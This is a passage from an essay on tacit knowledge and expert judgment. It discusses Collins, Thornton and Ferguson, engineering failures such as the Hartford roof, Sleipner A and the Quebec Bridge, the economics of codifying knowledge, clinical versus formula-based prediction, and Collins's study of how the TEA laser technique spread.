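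Collins addressed a similar worry in 2011, two years before Turner's paper. He treats the social as something that explains other things, though nobody can yet explain it. He compares it to gravity in Newton's physics, which plainly had effects although nobody could see or touch it. He also admitted an unresolved problem in his account, which is that he wants to study knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people while insisting that only people know things.

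The comparison with gravity gives Collins's theory too much credit. Newton's theory made exact predictions that its rivals could not match. Collins's theory predicts that outsiders will blunder when the social setting changes, but Turner's predicts the same thing with fewer assumptions, so on present evidence Turner's is stronger.

On either view, newcomers need to work among experienced people, so the question makes little difference to how an office should train them. It matters more when the experienced people disagree. If each has only her own habits, two engineers from the same firm could agree for twenty years and then disagree over an unusual roof, without either having failed to learn what the firm knew. Turner (2012) argues in *Making the Tacit Explicit* that when people put tacit knowledge into words, they compose a statement for a particular audience, using their ability to understand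 that audience, rather than retrieve a hidden sentence. A manual that works for one group of readers may therefore fail for another.

### Thornton: is this still about knowledge?

Thornton mainly objects to Collins's starting point. Collins contrasts tacit knowledge with what strings can convey, rather than with what people can tell, as Polanyi did, and he counts nearly everything physical as a string. He also allows that a person can make knowledge explicit by building a machine, so he concludes that bike-riding is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might use Polanyi's formula. Thornton finds this very odd. A rider's knowledge of how to balance does not change when somebody else builds a robot.

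Thornton makes the same point with three typists. An expert knows tacitly where the keys are, a beginner has to look for them, and a typing robot knows nothing. A theory of tacit knowledge ought to distinguish these cases, but Collins concentrates on the task, which is the same in all three. Thornton concludes that Collins has written about processes in the world and neglected how people know them.

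Thornton suspects that the problem began with Collins's reading of Wittgenstein. If someone is told to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding a 2 each time, he might write 82, 822, 8222. Collins inferred that no rule can contain all the rules for its own application, and that something unspoken has to fill the gap. Thornton thinks this led Collins to believe that words cannot express meaning by themselves, so he had to look for something more basic. But among people who share a practice, a stop sign means "stop", and regular drivers have no gap to fill. Thornton would therefore define the explicit as what people can put into words within a community that uses those words.

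Collins gives a partial answer in his 2011 remarks. He measures knowledge by what people can do, so a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, whether or not she knows how she does it. Knowledge is tacit until somebody makes it explicit, and he sees no puzzle in that change. He also concedes that he should have explained that building a machine makes knowledge explicit because nobody would build one without being able to use and interpret it.

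This brings people back into the account, but it does not answer Thornton's complaint, because the person who interprets the robot is usually not the person who rides the bicycle. The simplest fix is to separate two questions: whether anybody could describe or mechanize the task, and what a particular person can say about how she does it. Collins's classification is a good guide to the first, which is the question a factory faces when it considers buying a welding robot. If the factory's only skilled welder is retiring and it wants her to train a successor, it needs to know what she can explain, and it cannot learn that from a robot in another factory.

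## Ferguson: what engineers lose when formal analysis displaces judgment

Eugene Ferguson worried about what happens to engineers who rely only on knowledge that fits into equations. In *The Mind's Eye*, a 1977 article in Science, he argued that designers think largely in pictures and that engineering schools had stopped valuing this ability. He developed the argument in his 1992 book *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* and in *How Engineers Lose Touch*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology. In the magazine article, he blamed the neglect of visual thinking for a series of expensive and sometimes fatal failures.

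### Pictures before calculations

Ferguson says designers make the "big" decisions about form and arrangement by picturing the machine and drawing what they see in their minds. The first motorcycle designers had to decide where to put the engine, battery and fuel tank, and they couldn't get the answer from science. Someone designing a diesel engine has to choose between square corners in the combustion chamber, which give more volume, and rounded ones, which are stronger. Once these decisions are made, calculation may later determine details such as the thickness of a wall or the diameter of a pin.

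Drawings then carry the idea to other engineers. Around 1475 Francesco di Giorgio Martini drew a two-cylinder water pump worked by one man, in a manuscript he never published. Engineers copied the manuscript, and Leonardo da Vinci wrote notes in the margins of one copy. Ferguson found the same pump, only slightly changed, in books from 1607, 1739 and 1873 and in an American manual from 1943. Francesco's text made no sense without the drawings, and another engineer's notebook of similar machines had no words.

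Engineers did not always admit how they worked. Agostino Ramelli opened his 1588 book of machines with eight large pages arguing that all the mechanical arts rest on mathematics. Ferguson found no sign that Ramelli had used mathematics to design the machines in the rest of the book, which include a type of rotary pump that is now common.

This history shows that much engineering knowledge is nonverbal, but not that it is tacit. A drawing that strangers can use for more than four centuries is codified knowledge, even if it contains no words. The drawing leaves out why the designer preferred this arrangement to others, though, and it is useless to someone who cannot picture the parts moving. Ferguson's evidence about how designers think is weaker, because it consists mostly of stories about famous inventors. The canal engineer James Brindley, for example, would go to bed for up to three days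 with a hard problem and get up ready to build. Such stories cannot show how reliable mental picturing is, because nobody collected stories about engineers who pictured a machine just as vividly and got it wrong.

### Results are about the model

Before an engineer can analyse a structure, somebody has to replace it with a simplified model, and the results are true of that model. If the model omits something important, the results may show no sign of it, however precise they are. The graduate with the steel beam ran into this problem when she gave her model fixed ends. Ferguson adds that commercial software makes the problem worse, because the programmer has made assumptions that the user cannot easily discover.

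Ferguson illustrates the point with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A solenoid (an electromagnet) opened the valve, and a spring was supposed to close it when the current stopped. The designer of the control panel assumed the spring would always work, so he wired the indicator to show whether the solenoid was on. For more than two hours the indicator correctly showed the solenoid was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Ferguson thinks someone with experience of sticky valves might have questioned the design.

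In 1977 Ferguson predicted that technicians would keep the feel for real machines but lack the authority to make decisions, while the engineers in charge would not notice that they had lost it. He later described a case in Invention & Technology that fits this well. General Electric introduced a new refrigerator compressor in 1986 after cutting short its life tests. A technician with thirty years in the laboratory ran the tests and reported that although no compressor had failed, "they didn't look right, either." He had seen discoloured metal, worn-looking bearings and a black, oily crust. His superiors discounted his report, and the company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million. But the technician had put his reasons into words, so a better manual would not have prevented his superiors' mistake, which was to ignore him.

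### The Hartford roof

According to Hoke (2020), engineers often cite the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut as the archetypal case of overreliance on computers. The roof was a space frame, a lattice of steel bars in two flat layers joined by diagonals. It measured 91 by 110 metres and stood on four pylons, 25 metres above the arena floor. Martin and Delatte (2001) reconstruct the collapse in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, relying heavily on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the firm hired to investigate for the city.

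The designers built each bar from four steel angles arranged in a cross. This made the bars easy to connect but weak against bending and twisting, which the designers apparently assumed would be negligible. Their computer model included the bars of the two layers and the main diagonals but omitted the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer. It also placed the weight of the roof only at the main joints, although some of it rested on the middle of the bars. LZA concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the danger.

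A hand calculation shows why the bracing mattered so much. A long, thin bar under compression buckles sideways at a load of about

*P* = π²*EI* / *L*²

where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* measures how well the shape of the bar resists bending, and *L* is the distance between braces. The design called for a brace every 4.57 metres. As built, the bars along the edges of the roof had effective braces only every 9.14 metres. Doubling *L* divides *P* by four, so such a bar could carry only about a quarter of the load the designers expected.

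There were several warnings. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told the engineers that some joints were sagging too much. After jacks lifted the frame into place, it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted, and the engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that his panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay. A year after the roof was finished, a member of the public complained about the visible sag, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that all was well.

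The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot, but the designers had estimated 18. In an elastic structure, sag grows in proportion to load, so this error could explain sag about 28% greater than predicted, but not double the prediction. The frame had to be far more flexible than the model, and anyone who had asked why it sagged so much could have worked this out in a few minutes.

The roof fell at 4:19 in the morning on 18 January 1978, under the heaviest snow in its five years, a few hours after some 5,000 basketball fans had gone home. The total load was about half what the roof should have been able to carry. A second investigating firm agreed that there were gross design errors but thought the bars had failed first by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the design engineers disputed LZA's findings.

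Hartford supports Ferguson's warning about models. It gives less support to his claim that engineers need an intuitive feel to catch such errors, because the clearest warning was a measurement that differed from the prediction. The engineers used their judgment to explain the difference away. A written rule, such as "stop work if the sag is 20% more than predicted", would have served Hartford better than their judgment. On the other hand, a photograph taken during construction shows two bars visibly bowed. An experienced engineer would probably have recognized this as the start of buckling, but the construction manager had refused to pay for a structural engineer on site.

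*Do It Yourself* (American Institute of Steel Construction, 2009) uses Hartford to argue that engineers who check members by hand gradually learn which forces are likely to cause trouble. On this view, calculation is one way people acquire judgment.

### Sleipner A

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a trial lowering. Everybody on board escaped, but the loss was about $700 million. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps called tricells where the cells met. Water filled the tricells, and its pressure broke one of the walls.

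The designers had used the finite element method, in which a computer divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces and calculates approximate stresses in each. The mesh around the tricells was too crude, and the analysis understated the shear force, which tends to slice through the wall near its ends. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) gives the shortfall as 43%. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association for users of engineering simulation, gives about 45%, and an account based on a report by the research institute SINTEF gives 47%. The true force was therefore 1.75 to 1.9 times the calculated one.

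NAFEMS shows that nobody needed a computer to find it. The wall acts as a beam between two supports, with water pressing evenly along it, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. If the pressure is *p* and the wall spans a length *s*, the shear force at each end is

*V* = *ps* / 2

for every metre of the wall's height. In NAFEMS's simplified version of the tricell, the wall spans 5 metres. Under 65 metres of water, the depth at which the real wall broke, the pressure is about 640 kilonewtons per square metre, and the force at each end is about 1,600 kilonewtons. An engineer who compared this with the computer's figure would have seen at once that something was wrong.

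The hand check might still not have saved the platform. In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) found a second error, in the design code. (This is Michael Collins, the engineer, not the sociologist. The firm that designed the platform had hired him and Frank Vecchio to study the failure.) The wall had to carry 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have held to a depth of 105 metres. The code's formula for shear strength gave a failure depth of 120 metres. If that figure assumes the correct shear force, as it seems to, an engineer who worked out the force by hand and then followed the code would have passed the wall.

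An old habit of putting in plenty of stirrups, the steel ties that hold concrete together against shear, might have saved it. The stirrups stopped just below where the wall broke. Collins and colleagues calculate that the wall would have held against another 20 metres of water if the designers had continued them upwards. The owners needed a replacement quickly, so engineers designed it with the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. They had finished the design and built most of the structure before the new computer results arrived.

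Wackers argues that the error in the designers' results was easy to see only for someone who already knew which wall broke. The software checked several thousand places on the structure for several hundred combinations of loads, and the company had successfully built eleven such platforms before. Wackers rejects the usual verdict that the designers made an elementary mistake, a view he heard from a Norwegian professor who said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong.

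He is right that investigators knew where to look because of hindsight, but the history he recounts weakens his conclusion that there was "no error". The company had found cracks at the corners of the tricells on a platform in the 1970s, so its engineers knew these corners were vulnerable. They thought they had solved the problem by changing the shape and the reinforcement. Given that history, it was reasonable to expect them to spend half an hour on arithmetic for the tricell walls.

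### Challenger

Ferguson also counted the space shuttle Challenger as a flawed design. It broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in the forecast cold, but managers overruled them. The dispute can look like one that experienced engineers lost to people who trusted only numbers.

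In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) describes starting from a similar story, expecting to find misconduct by managers under pressure to launch. After working through NASA's records, she concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers had treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the next safe flight had become a precedent for accepting more. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written these assessments themselves.

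Warnings had also lost their force. In 1985 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned of "catastrophe" in a memo. The word was less alarming within NASA than it sounds to an outsider, because NASA used it as an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had that rating.

When the engineers objected the night before the launch, their colleagues wanted evidence strong enough to overturn years of their own analysis. Boisjoly had seen that soot blew past the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight, but this had also happened on a warm flight. He later told the Presidential Commission that he could not quantify his concern. According to Columbia Magazine's summary of Vaughan's account, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly.

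The forecast temperature was far below that of any earlier launch, so past flights could not have proved the launch safe either. In such a case, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, so the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. This is true even if the engineers' instincts were not always reliable, as when their experience of safe landings helped persuade them, wrongly, that eroded O-rings were acceptable.

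### When judgment replaces calculation

On 29 August 1907 a railway bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed more than seventy workers. Ferguson quotes a reporter for Engineering News, who found the steel excellent but noticed that the designers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous pillars. "We know the material," the reporter wrote, but not "the composite, the structure." Ferguson concludes in Invention & Technology that the theory behind the bridge lacked the support of experience.

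That is true, but he leaves out facts that weaken his argument. The consulting engineer was Theodore Cooper, one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America. Cooper had the main span lengthened from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, and the designers did not recalculate the bridge's weight before working out the forces in it. By the time the true weight became known, much of the steel was finished, and Cooper judged the extra stress tolerable. He had also resisted a proposal to have another engineer check his decisions. The Royal Commission that investigated the collapse blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and the designing engineer, and called the failure to revise the assumed weight a grave error.

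A routine calculation might have stopped construction of the bridge, and Cooper's reputation made it easier for everyone to skip it. As a remedy, Ferguson endorses the British engineer Alfred Pugsley's suggestion that the chief engineer of a pioneering project should have a "sparring partner", a senior colleague who sees all the same information and whom the chief cannot ignore.

Ralph Peck, an American soils and foundations engineer, described judgment in a way that fits these cases better than a contrast between intuition and analysis. In a 1962 paper he listed three things an engineer needs for work below ground: knowledge of precedents, familiarity with soil mechanics, and a working knowledge of geology. Only soil mechanics is theory. Peck also stressed a sense of proportion, which lets an engineer tell whether a calculated result is reasonable. The doubled sag at Hartford would have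 troubled an engineer with that sense. The Quebec bridge had no adequate precedent, because nobody had built compression members of that kind on such a scale, and Cooper's long experience of smaller bridges was a poor guide to how much load those members could bear.

### What failures can show

Ferguson wrote that nearly all engineering failures result from faulty judgments rather than faulty calculations. But at Sleipner a calculation was wrong by nearly half. One can still call this a failure of judgment because somebody chose a poor mesh and trusted it, but by that standard almost any mistake is a failure of judgment, and Ferguson's claim has little content.

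He also chose his examples because they were failures, so it is hard to learn from them how often a practice leads to disaster. Suppose 50 large roofs sag much further than predicted, engineers explain the sagging away each time, and two of the roofs collapse. Anyone who studies only the collapses will find that engineers ignored a warning in every case. But the other 48 roofs also sagged and stayed up. The chance of collapse after such a warning is therefore 4%, which is high enough to justify stopping work to check, but far from the near certainty that the case studies suggest.

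The cases are therefore good reason to take inexpensive precautions, such as a hand calculation or an independent review. They are much weaker evidence for Ferguson's claim that engineers' judgment had declined since the schools turned to analysis. To support it, he would need failure rates for comparable structures before and after the change, and he gives none. The Quebec Bridge also collapsed long before the schools changed.

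Case studies of disasters also leave out the waste caused by misplaced caution. Hardly anyone writes about the sound roof that a nervous engineer had strengthened unnecessarily, or the launch that managers postponed on a mistaken hunch. To find out whether experts' judgment is better than a formula, researchers have to test both on the same cases, chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. Psychologists have run such tests since the mid-twentieth century.

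## The case for writing knowledge down and trusting formulas

Economists argue that people leave much of their knowledge unwritten only because writing it down isn't worth the time and money. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas on the same cases, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If both groups are right, many organizations rely on people's memory and judgment when they could have had something more reliable in writing.

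### Codebooks out of sight

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that economists had fallen into the habit of calling knowledge tacit whenever they could not see it written down. According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, Cowan, David and Foray set aside as "not very interesting" any knowledge that nobody could put into words. They concentrated on knowledge that people could put into words but apparently had not.

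Some knowledge that seems tacit is already written down. Cowan and his co-authors use the word *codebook* for any text that a group accepts as the authority on what its messages mean. A team of scientists may know its codebook so well that nobody opens it unless there is a dispute or someone's memory fails. A visitor sees them working without documents and wrongly concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and his co-authors think many studies reporting a crucial role for tacit knowledge made this mistake.

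The senior engineer with the steel beam could easily mislead a visitor in this way. Standard tables of beam formulas show how much more a beam sags when its ends can rotate. She learned this as a student and no longer looks it up, so her apparent intuition is partly textbook knowledge.

But the graduate had probably passed an examination on the same tables, so both women had the codebook, and only one saw that it mattered. Finding a codebook behind a skill therefore proves less than Cowan and his co-authors suggest, and would show that the text is enough only if newcomers who had read it performed like the people who had absorbed it.

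People who agree about what they are doing seldom ask for written procedures, so the lack of a codebook may have little to do with the nature of the knowledge. Cowan and his co-authors think such unwritten agreement is common in large organizations. When a dispute breaks out, a body with authority may settle it by writing a codebook. If there is no such body, people often defer to a guru instead. On this account, an office could follow the same unwritten habit for decades just because nobody had challenged it.

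### When writing it down pays

Producing a codebook can have a high fixed cost, because somebody may first have to work out the concepts and vocabulary. Once it exists, an extra copy costs almost nothing. If *F* is the cost of writing it, *n* the number of people who will use it and *s* the saving for each of them, writing it down pays when

*n* × *s* > *F*

Suppose the senior engineer needs 500 hours, or about three months, to write her hundred pages on modelling errors. Suppose too that the manual saves each graduate 20 hours of hunting for mistakes, after subtracting the time it takes to read. It then needs 25 readers to save as much time as it took to write. In an office with two graduates, she would spend 500 hours to save 40. If a professional body gave the same manual to 5,000 graduates, it would save 100,000 hours, or 200 times as long as she spent writing it.

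Someone also has to keep the manual up to date. If this takes *m* hours a year, and *n* now stands for the number of new readers each year, the manual pays for itself within *T* years when

*T* × (*n* × *s* − *m*) > *F*

If the manual needs 50 hours of upkeep a year, an office that hires two graduates annually loses 10 hours a year and never recovers the time spent writing it. A firm that hires ten saves a net 150 hours a year and recovers the writing time after three years and four months. If that firm changes its software every three years and has to rewrite the manual each time, it would do better to let the senior engineer explain things in person.

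The people who would have to write knowledge down are often not the ones who would benefit. Fifty small offices with one graduate each would together save 1,000 hours from a manual that takes 500 hours to write, but each would save only 20, so none of them writes it. A firm may also keep its methods unwritten on purpose, since rivals could copy a document more easily than a habit. How much people have written down is therefore a poor guide to how much they could write. In Collins's terms, much relational tacit knowledge stays tacit for economic reasons.

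The hardest quantity to estimate is *s*, because whoever writes a manual may record the wrong things. Kimble cites Xerox. In its early attempts to manage knowledge, the company recorded how it thought employees should do their work but ignored what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital. Upkeep is also expensive where a group's working language keeps changing. Cowan and his co-authors themselves warn that too much codification can lock an organization into obsolete ways of thinking.

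### Asking experts what they noticed

An expert's knowledge is hard to record just by asking her for it, because people are poor at explaining their own decisions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose title reverses Polanyi's slogan. An expert may leave out what guided her, and may also give reasons that played no part in her decision.

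Researchers have therefore developed structured interviews called *cognitive task analysis*. The interviewer takes an expert through particular incidents, rather than asking her how she does her job, and infers from her answers which cues she used. The interviewer might ask the senior engineer which model she last rejected, what she looked at first and what she had expected to see there.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe how Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method with nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the researchers asked about specific babies, the nurses identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection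 in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a course for new nurses, which many hospitals have since used.

This is a good reason not to give up as soon as an expert says she cannot explain what she does. If the hospital had only asked its nurses to write a manual, it would have received very little and might have concluded that their skill could not be put into words.

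It is weaker evidence that the course works. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but they give no figures for how much it improved new nurses' performance. A fair test would assign new nurses at random to the course or to ordinary training, then compare how early each group caught infections and how many false alarms it raised. False alarms matter because a nurse interviewed about a baby who fell ill may recall whatever looks ominous in hindsight. To find out whether a cue is useful, researchers must also check how often it appears in babies who stay well.

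### Formulas against clinicians

Writing down an expert's judgment is worthwhile only if the judgment is good. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book comparing two ways of making a prediction from information about a person. Grove and Meehl later defined them precisely in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the *clinical* method, someone thinks the information over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the *mechanical* method, an explicit procedure such as an equation produces the conclusion. The information can include an interviewer's ratings, so a mechanical method can still use human observations.

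Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, most of them on clinical psychologists, that compared people's predictions with those of formulas for things like success at college, relapse and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglect *base rates*, or how common an outcome is to begin with. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients become violent, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those 50 and in 20% of the others. The sign will appear in 40 patients who become violent and 190 who do not, so a patient who shows it has only a 17% chance of becoming violent. But a clinician who remembers that most violent patients had the sign may think violence likely.

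Experts can also reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this matters. He gave 29 clinicians the scores of 861 patients on the 11 scales of a personality test and asked them to decide whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' diagnoses had been established independently. He used regression to estimate how heavily each clinician weighted each scale, then compared the resulting formula with the clinician on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

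This sounds impossible, since the formula contained nothing except the clinician's own habits. The explanation is that a judgment consists of a steady policy plus random variation, caused by things like fatigue or the previous case. If the random part has no connection with the truth, then

*r*(judgment, truth) = *r*(policy, truth) × √*k*

where *r* is the correlation, a measure of how closely two things vary together, and *k* is the share of the variation in the judgments that comes from the policy. If the policy correlates at 0.5 with the truth and *k* is 0.64, the clinician's judgments correlate at only 0.4. The formula keeps the policy and discards the rest.

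Goldberg also did not need his clinicians to explain how they weighed the scales, because he could work it out from their decisions. For tasks like this, tacit judgment can be codified, and codifying it makes it more accurate. But the clinicians and the formula used only the same 11 numbers. A clinician who met the patient might notice something those numbers did not include.

The largest review of such comparisons is by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They gathered 136 studies that compared the accuracy of the two methods in predicting human health and behaviour, and left out subjects such as horse races and weather. Kahneman and Klein give the count:

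| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical method more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No clear difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinical method more accurate | 8 | 6% |

On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. They did especially well at predicting outcomes such as college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. The advantage is modest, and nearly half the studies found no difference. But even when accuracy is equal, there is reason to prefer a formula if it costs less to use, and anyone can inspect and correct it.

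Reviews of this research suggest dividing the work between people and formulas. Kuncel (2013) reports that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. An experienced bridge inspector might therefore rate each bridge's rust, cracks and drainage, and a formula could use those ratings to rank the bridges for repair.

Grove's team did not study engineering, and engineers often lack what a statistical formula requires. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements: a trustworthy list of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit large enough to justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change soon. A highway authority with records of thousands of ordinary bridges may be able to meet them, but the designers of the Quebec Bridge, who had no adequate precedent, could not. They could still calculate the bridge's weight, because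 that calculation relies on physics, not on records of earlier collapses.

### Seven engineers and an embankment

In a study published in 1976, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soils and foundations, to predict the height at which an embankment would fail. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. According to the usual account of the study, none of the seven ranges contained it.

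If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly, three or four of the seven ranges should have contained the answer. The chance of seven misses would then be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, if the judgments were independent, but all seven concerned the same embankment. If the clay beneath it was unforeseeably unusual, all the engineers could have missed for the same reason. Their predictions are therefore closer to one test than to seven, and researchers would need predictions for many embankments to measure how overconfident such experts are.

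The study is also poor evidence that engineers should replace judgment with formulas, because experts in this field normally base such predictions on calculations. It calls into question their sense of how far those calculations could be wrong. That affects safety, since an engineer who is sure the true strength is close to her estimate will see less need for a large margin.

### When an intuition deserves trust

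Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition seemed to work. They expected to disagree, but after collaborating for several years they found that they mostly agreed.

Klein did his formative research on the commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders under pressure thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They recognized the type of fire, imagined how a plan would work out, and changed the plan if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training. After each interview he felt sure that he knew how the candidate would perform, but the training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless. He felt just as sure about the next candidate even after learning this, and he called the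 feeling the *illusion of validity*.

Klein's and Kahneman's schools disagreed partly because they used different standards for judging experts. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare them with less able practitioners. Those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available formula. A psychiatrist could easily do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

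Kahneman and Klein concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if it meets two conditions:

- *A regular environment.* There must be stable relationships between cues that a person could observe and what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Share prices give almost no such signs, because traders would already have acted on them.
- *An opportunity to learn.* The person needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

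Regular feedback is harmful if it is misleading. One early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients' tongues with unwashed hands and so infected them himself. Each new case increased his confidence in his intuition.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell whether their own hunches come from skill or from a crude shortcut, so an outsider should judge a hunch by the expert's environment and history, not by how confident the expert is. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

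Expertise can also vary between tasks in the same job. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many professions and found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. He found both among nurses, physicians and auditors. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud.

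Engineers' expertise is probably patchy in the same way. The senior engineer has checked hundreds of computer models, and each time she could find out within minutes whether her suspicion was right. Beams also behave regularly, so her instinct about the shape of the sag meets both conditions. Her instinct about how close a structure is to collapse is much less trustworthy. Engineers design structures not to fail, and a wall that stands for forty years looks the same whether it is 10% stronger than it needs to be or three times as strong as it needs to be, so she learns little about the margin from structures that stand. The seven geotechnical engineers may have had this problem too, since few embankments are loaded until they fail.

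Kahneman and Klein take a more favorable view of engineers. They suggest that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error know the limits of their expertise. Their example is a structural engineer who refers a question about unfamiliar materials to someone else. But recognizing that a question belongs to another specialist is easier than recognizing uncertainty within one's own specialty, and Hynes and Vanmarcke set the harder task.

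### The reader and the broken leg

Critics of codification have two serious replies. One is that a text is useless without a reader who can apply it. Kimble reports Paul Duguid's version, which uses Ryle's regress to argue against the economists' codebooks.

Advocates can accept this and keep most of their case. A manual only has to save time for people who already have the necessary background, and the regress does not stop it from doing so. But if only half of the graduates can apply the senior engineer's manual, the average saving falls from 20 hours to 10, and the number of readers needed to break even doubles to 50. If an organization closes its training program because it now has a manual, the saving may fall to nothing.

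The other reply is that a formula can miss a rare fact that decides the outcome. Meehl gave the classic example himself. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict he stays at home this week. A sensible statistician would have left broken legs out of the formula because they are too uncommon.

Letting experts overrule the formula when they see a broken leg can lower accuracy, because they see too many broken legs. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and two of its 20 errors involve a real broken leg. An expert who reverses only those two answers raises the score to 82. If she also reverses 20 ordinary answers because something feels unusual, about 16 of those were right and 4 were wrong, so the score falls to 70. This may be why clinicians did better than the formula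 in only 8 of the 136 studies, even though they often had more information.

Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge an engineer, though, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose an extra check of a roof costs $5,000 and a collapse costs $50 million. Checking whenever an experienced engineer feels uneasy is then worthwhile even if she is nearly always wrong, as long as her unease prevents a collapse more than once in 10,000 times. The same reasoning doesn't justify letting her overrule a warning. At Hartford and Quebec, respected engineers used their judgment to explain away numbers that should have stopped the work. Under a sound rule, an engineer could add a check on judgment alone but would need evidence to remove one that the formula requires.

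Such a rule depends on engineers staying attentive. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An engineer who only reads the formula's answers may also lose the practice that helps her recognize exceptions. Her office could reduce both problems by asking her to write down her own estimate before she sees the formula's. This would take a minute or two, and each comparison would give her the quick, clear feedback that sound intuition depends on.

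## Can a difficult technique be copied without meeting someone who has mastered it?

The laser that Harry Collins studied for his dissertation is a convenient test of whether a technique can be copied from documents, because it is easy to tell whether the laser works. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found nobody who had built one using written sources alone. This counts against the view of advocates of codification, who would expect a competent laboratory to be able to copy a new technique from a good enough document.

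### A laser that nobody built from papers

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser passes an electric discharge through carbon dioxide gas, which absorbs energy from the discharge and releases it as a beam of infrared light. Higher pressure allows a more powerful beam, but above a small fraction of atmospheric pressure the current usually collapses into an arc, a thin spark that misses most of the gas. Physicists at a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by using pulses of current too short for an arc to form. They also sent the current across the path of the beam instead of along it, which shortened the distance the current had to travel and kept the voltage manageable.

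The laser was working early in 1968, but its design stayed secret for two years, and most British scientists first heard of it from a short note in New Scientist in January 1970. Copying it looked like a modest project. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was working on it. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through applications for research grants, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. He found three of the seven laboratories through the questionnaire, four through the grant applications and one through the citations, but none that he had missed.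 He then interviewed the scientists and compared the details of their lasers, which helped him work out who had learned what from whom. Later he visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

Every laboratory that had learned to build a working laser had been in contact with a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Several attempts to work from written sources had failed. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and both failed. Two cases are not many, but the result makes sense, because someone who can only repeat what he has heard is unlikely to spot a mistake in another person's setup.

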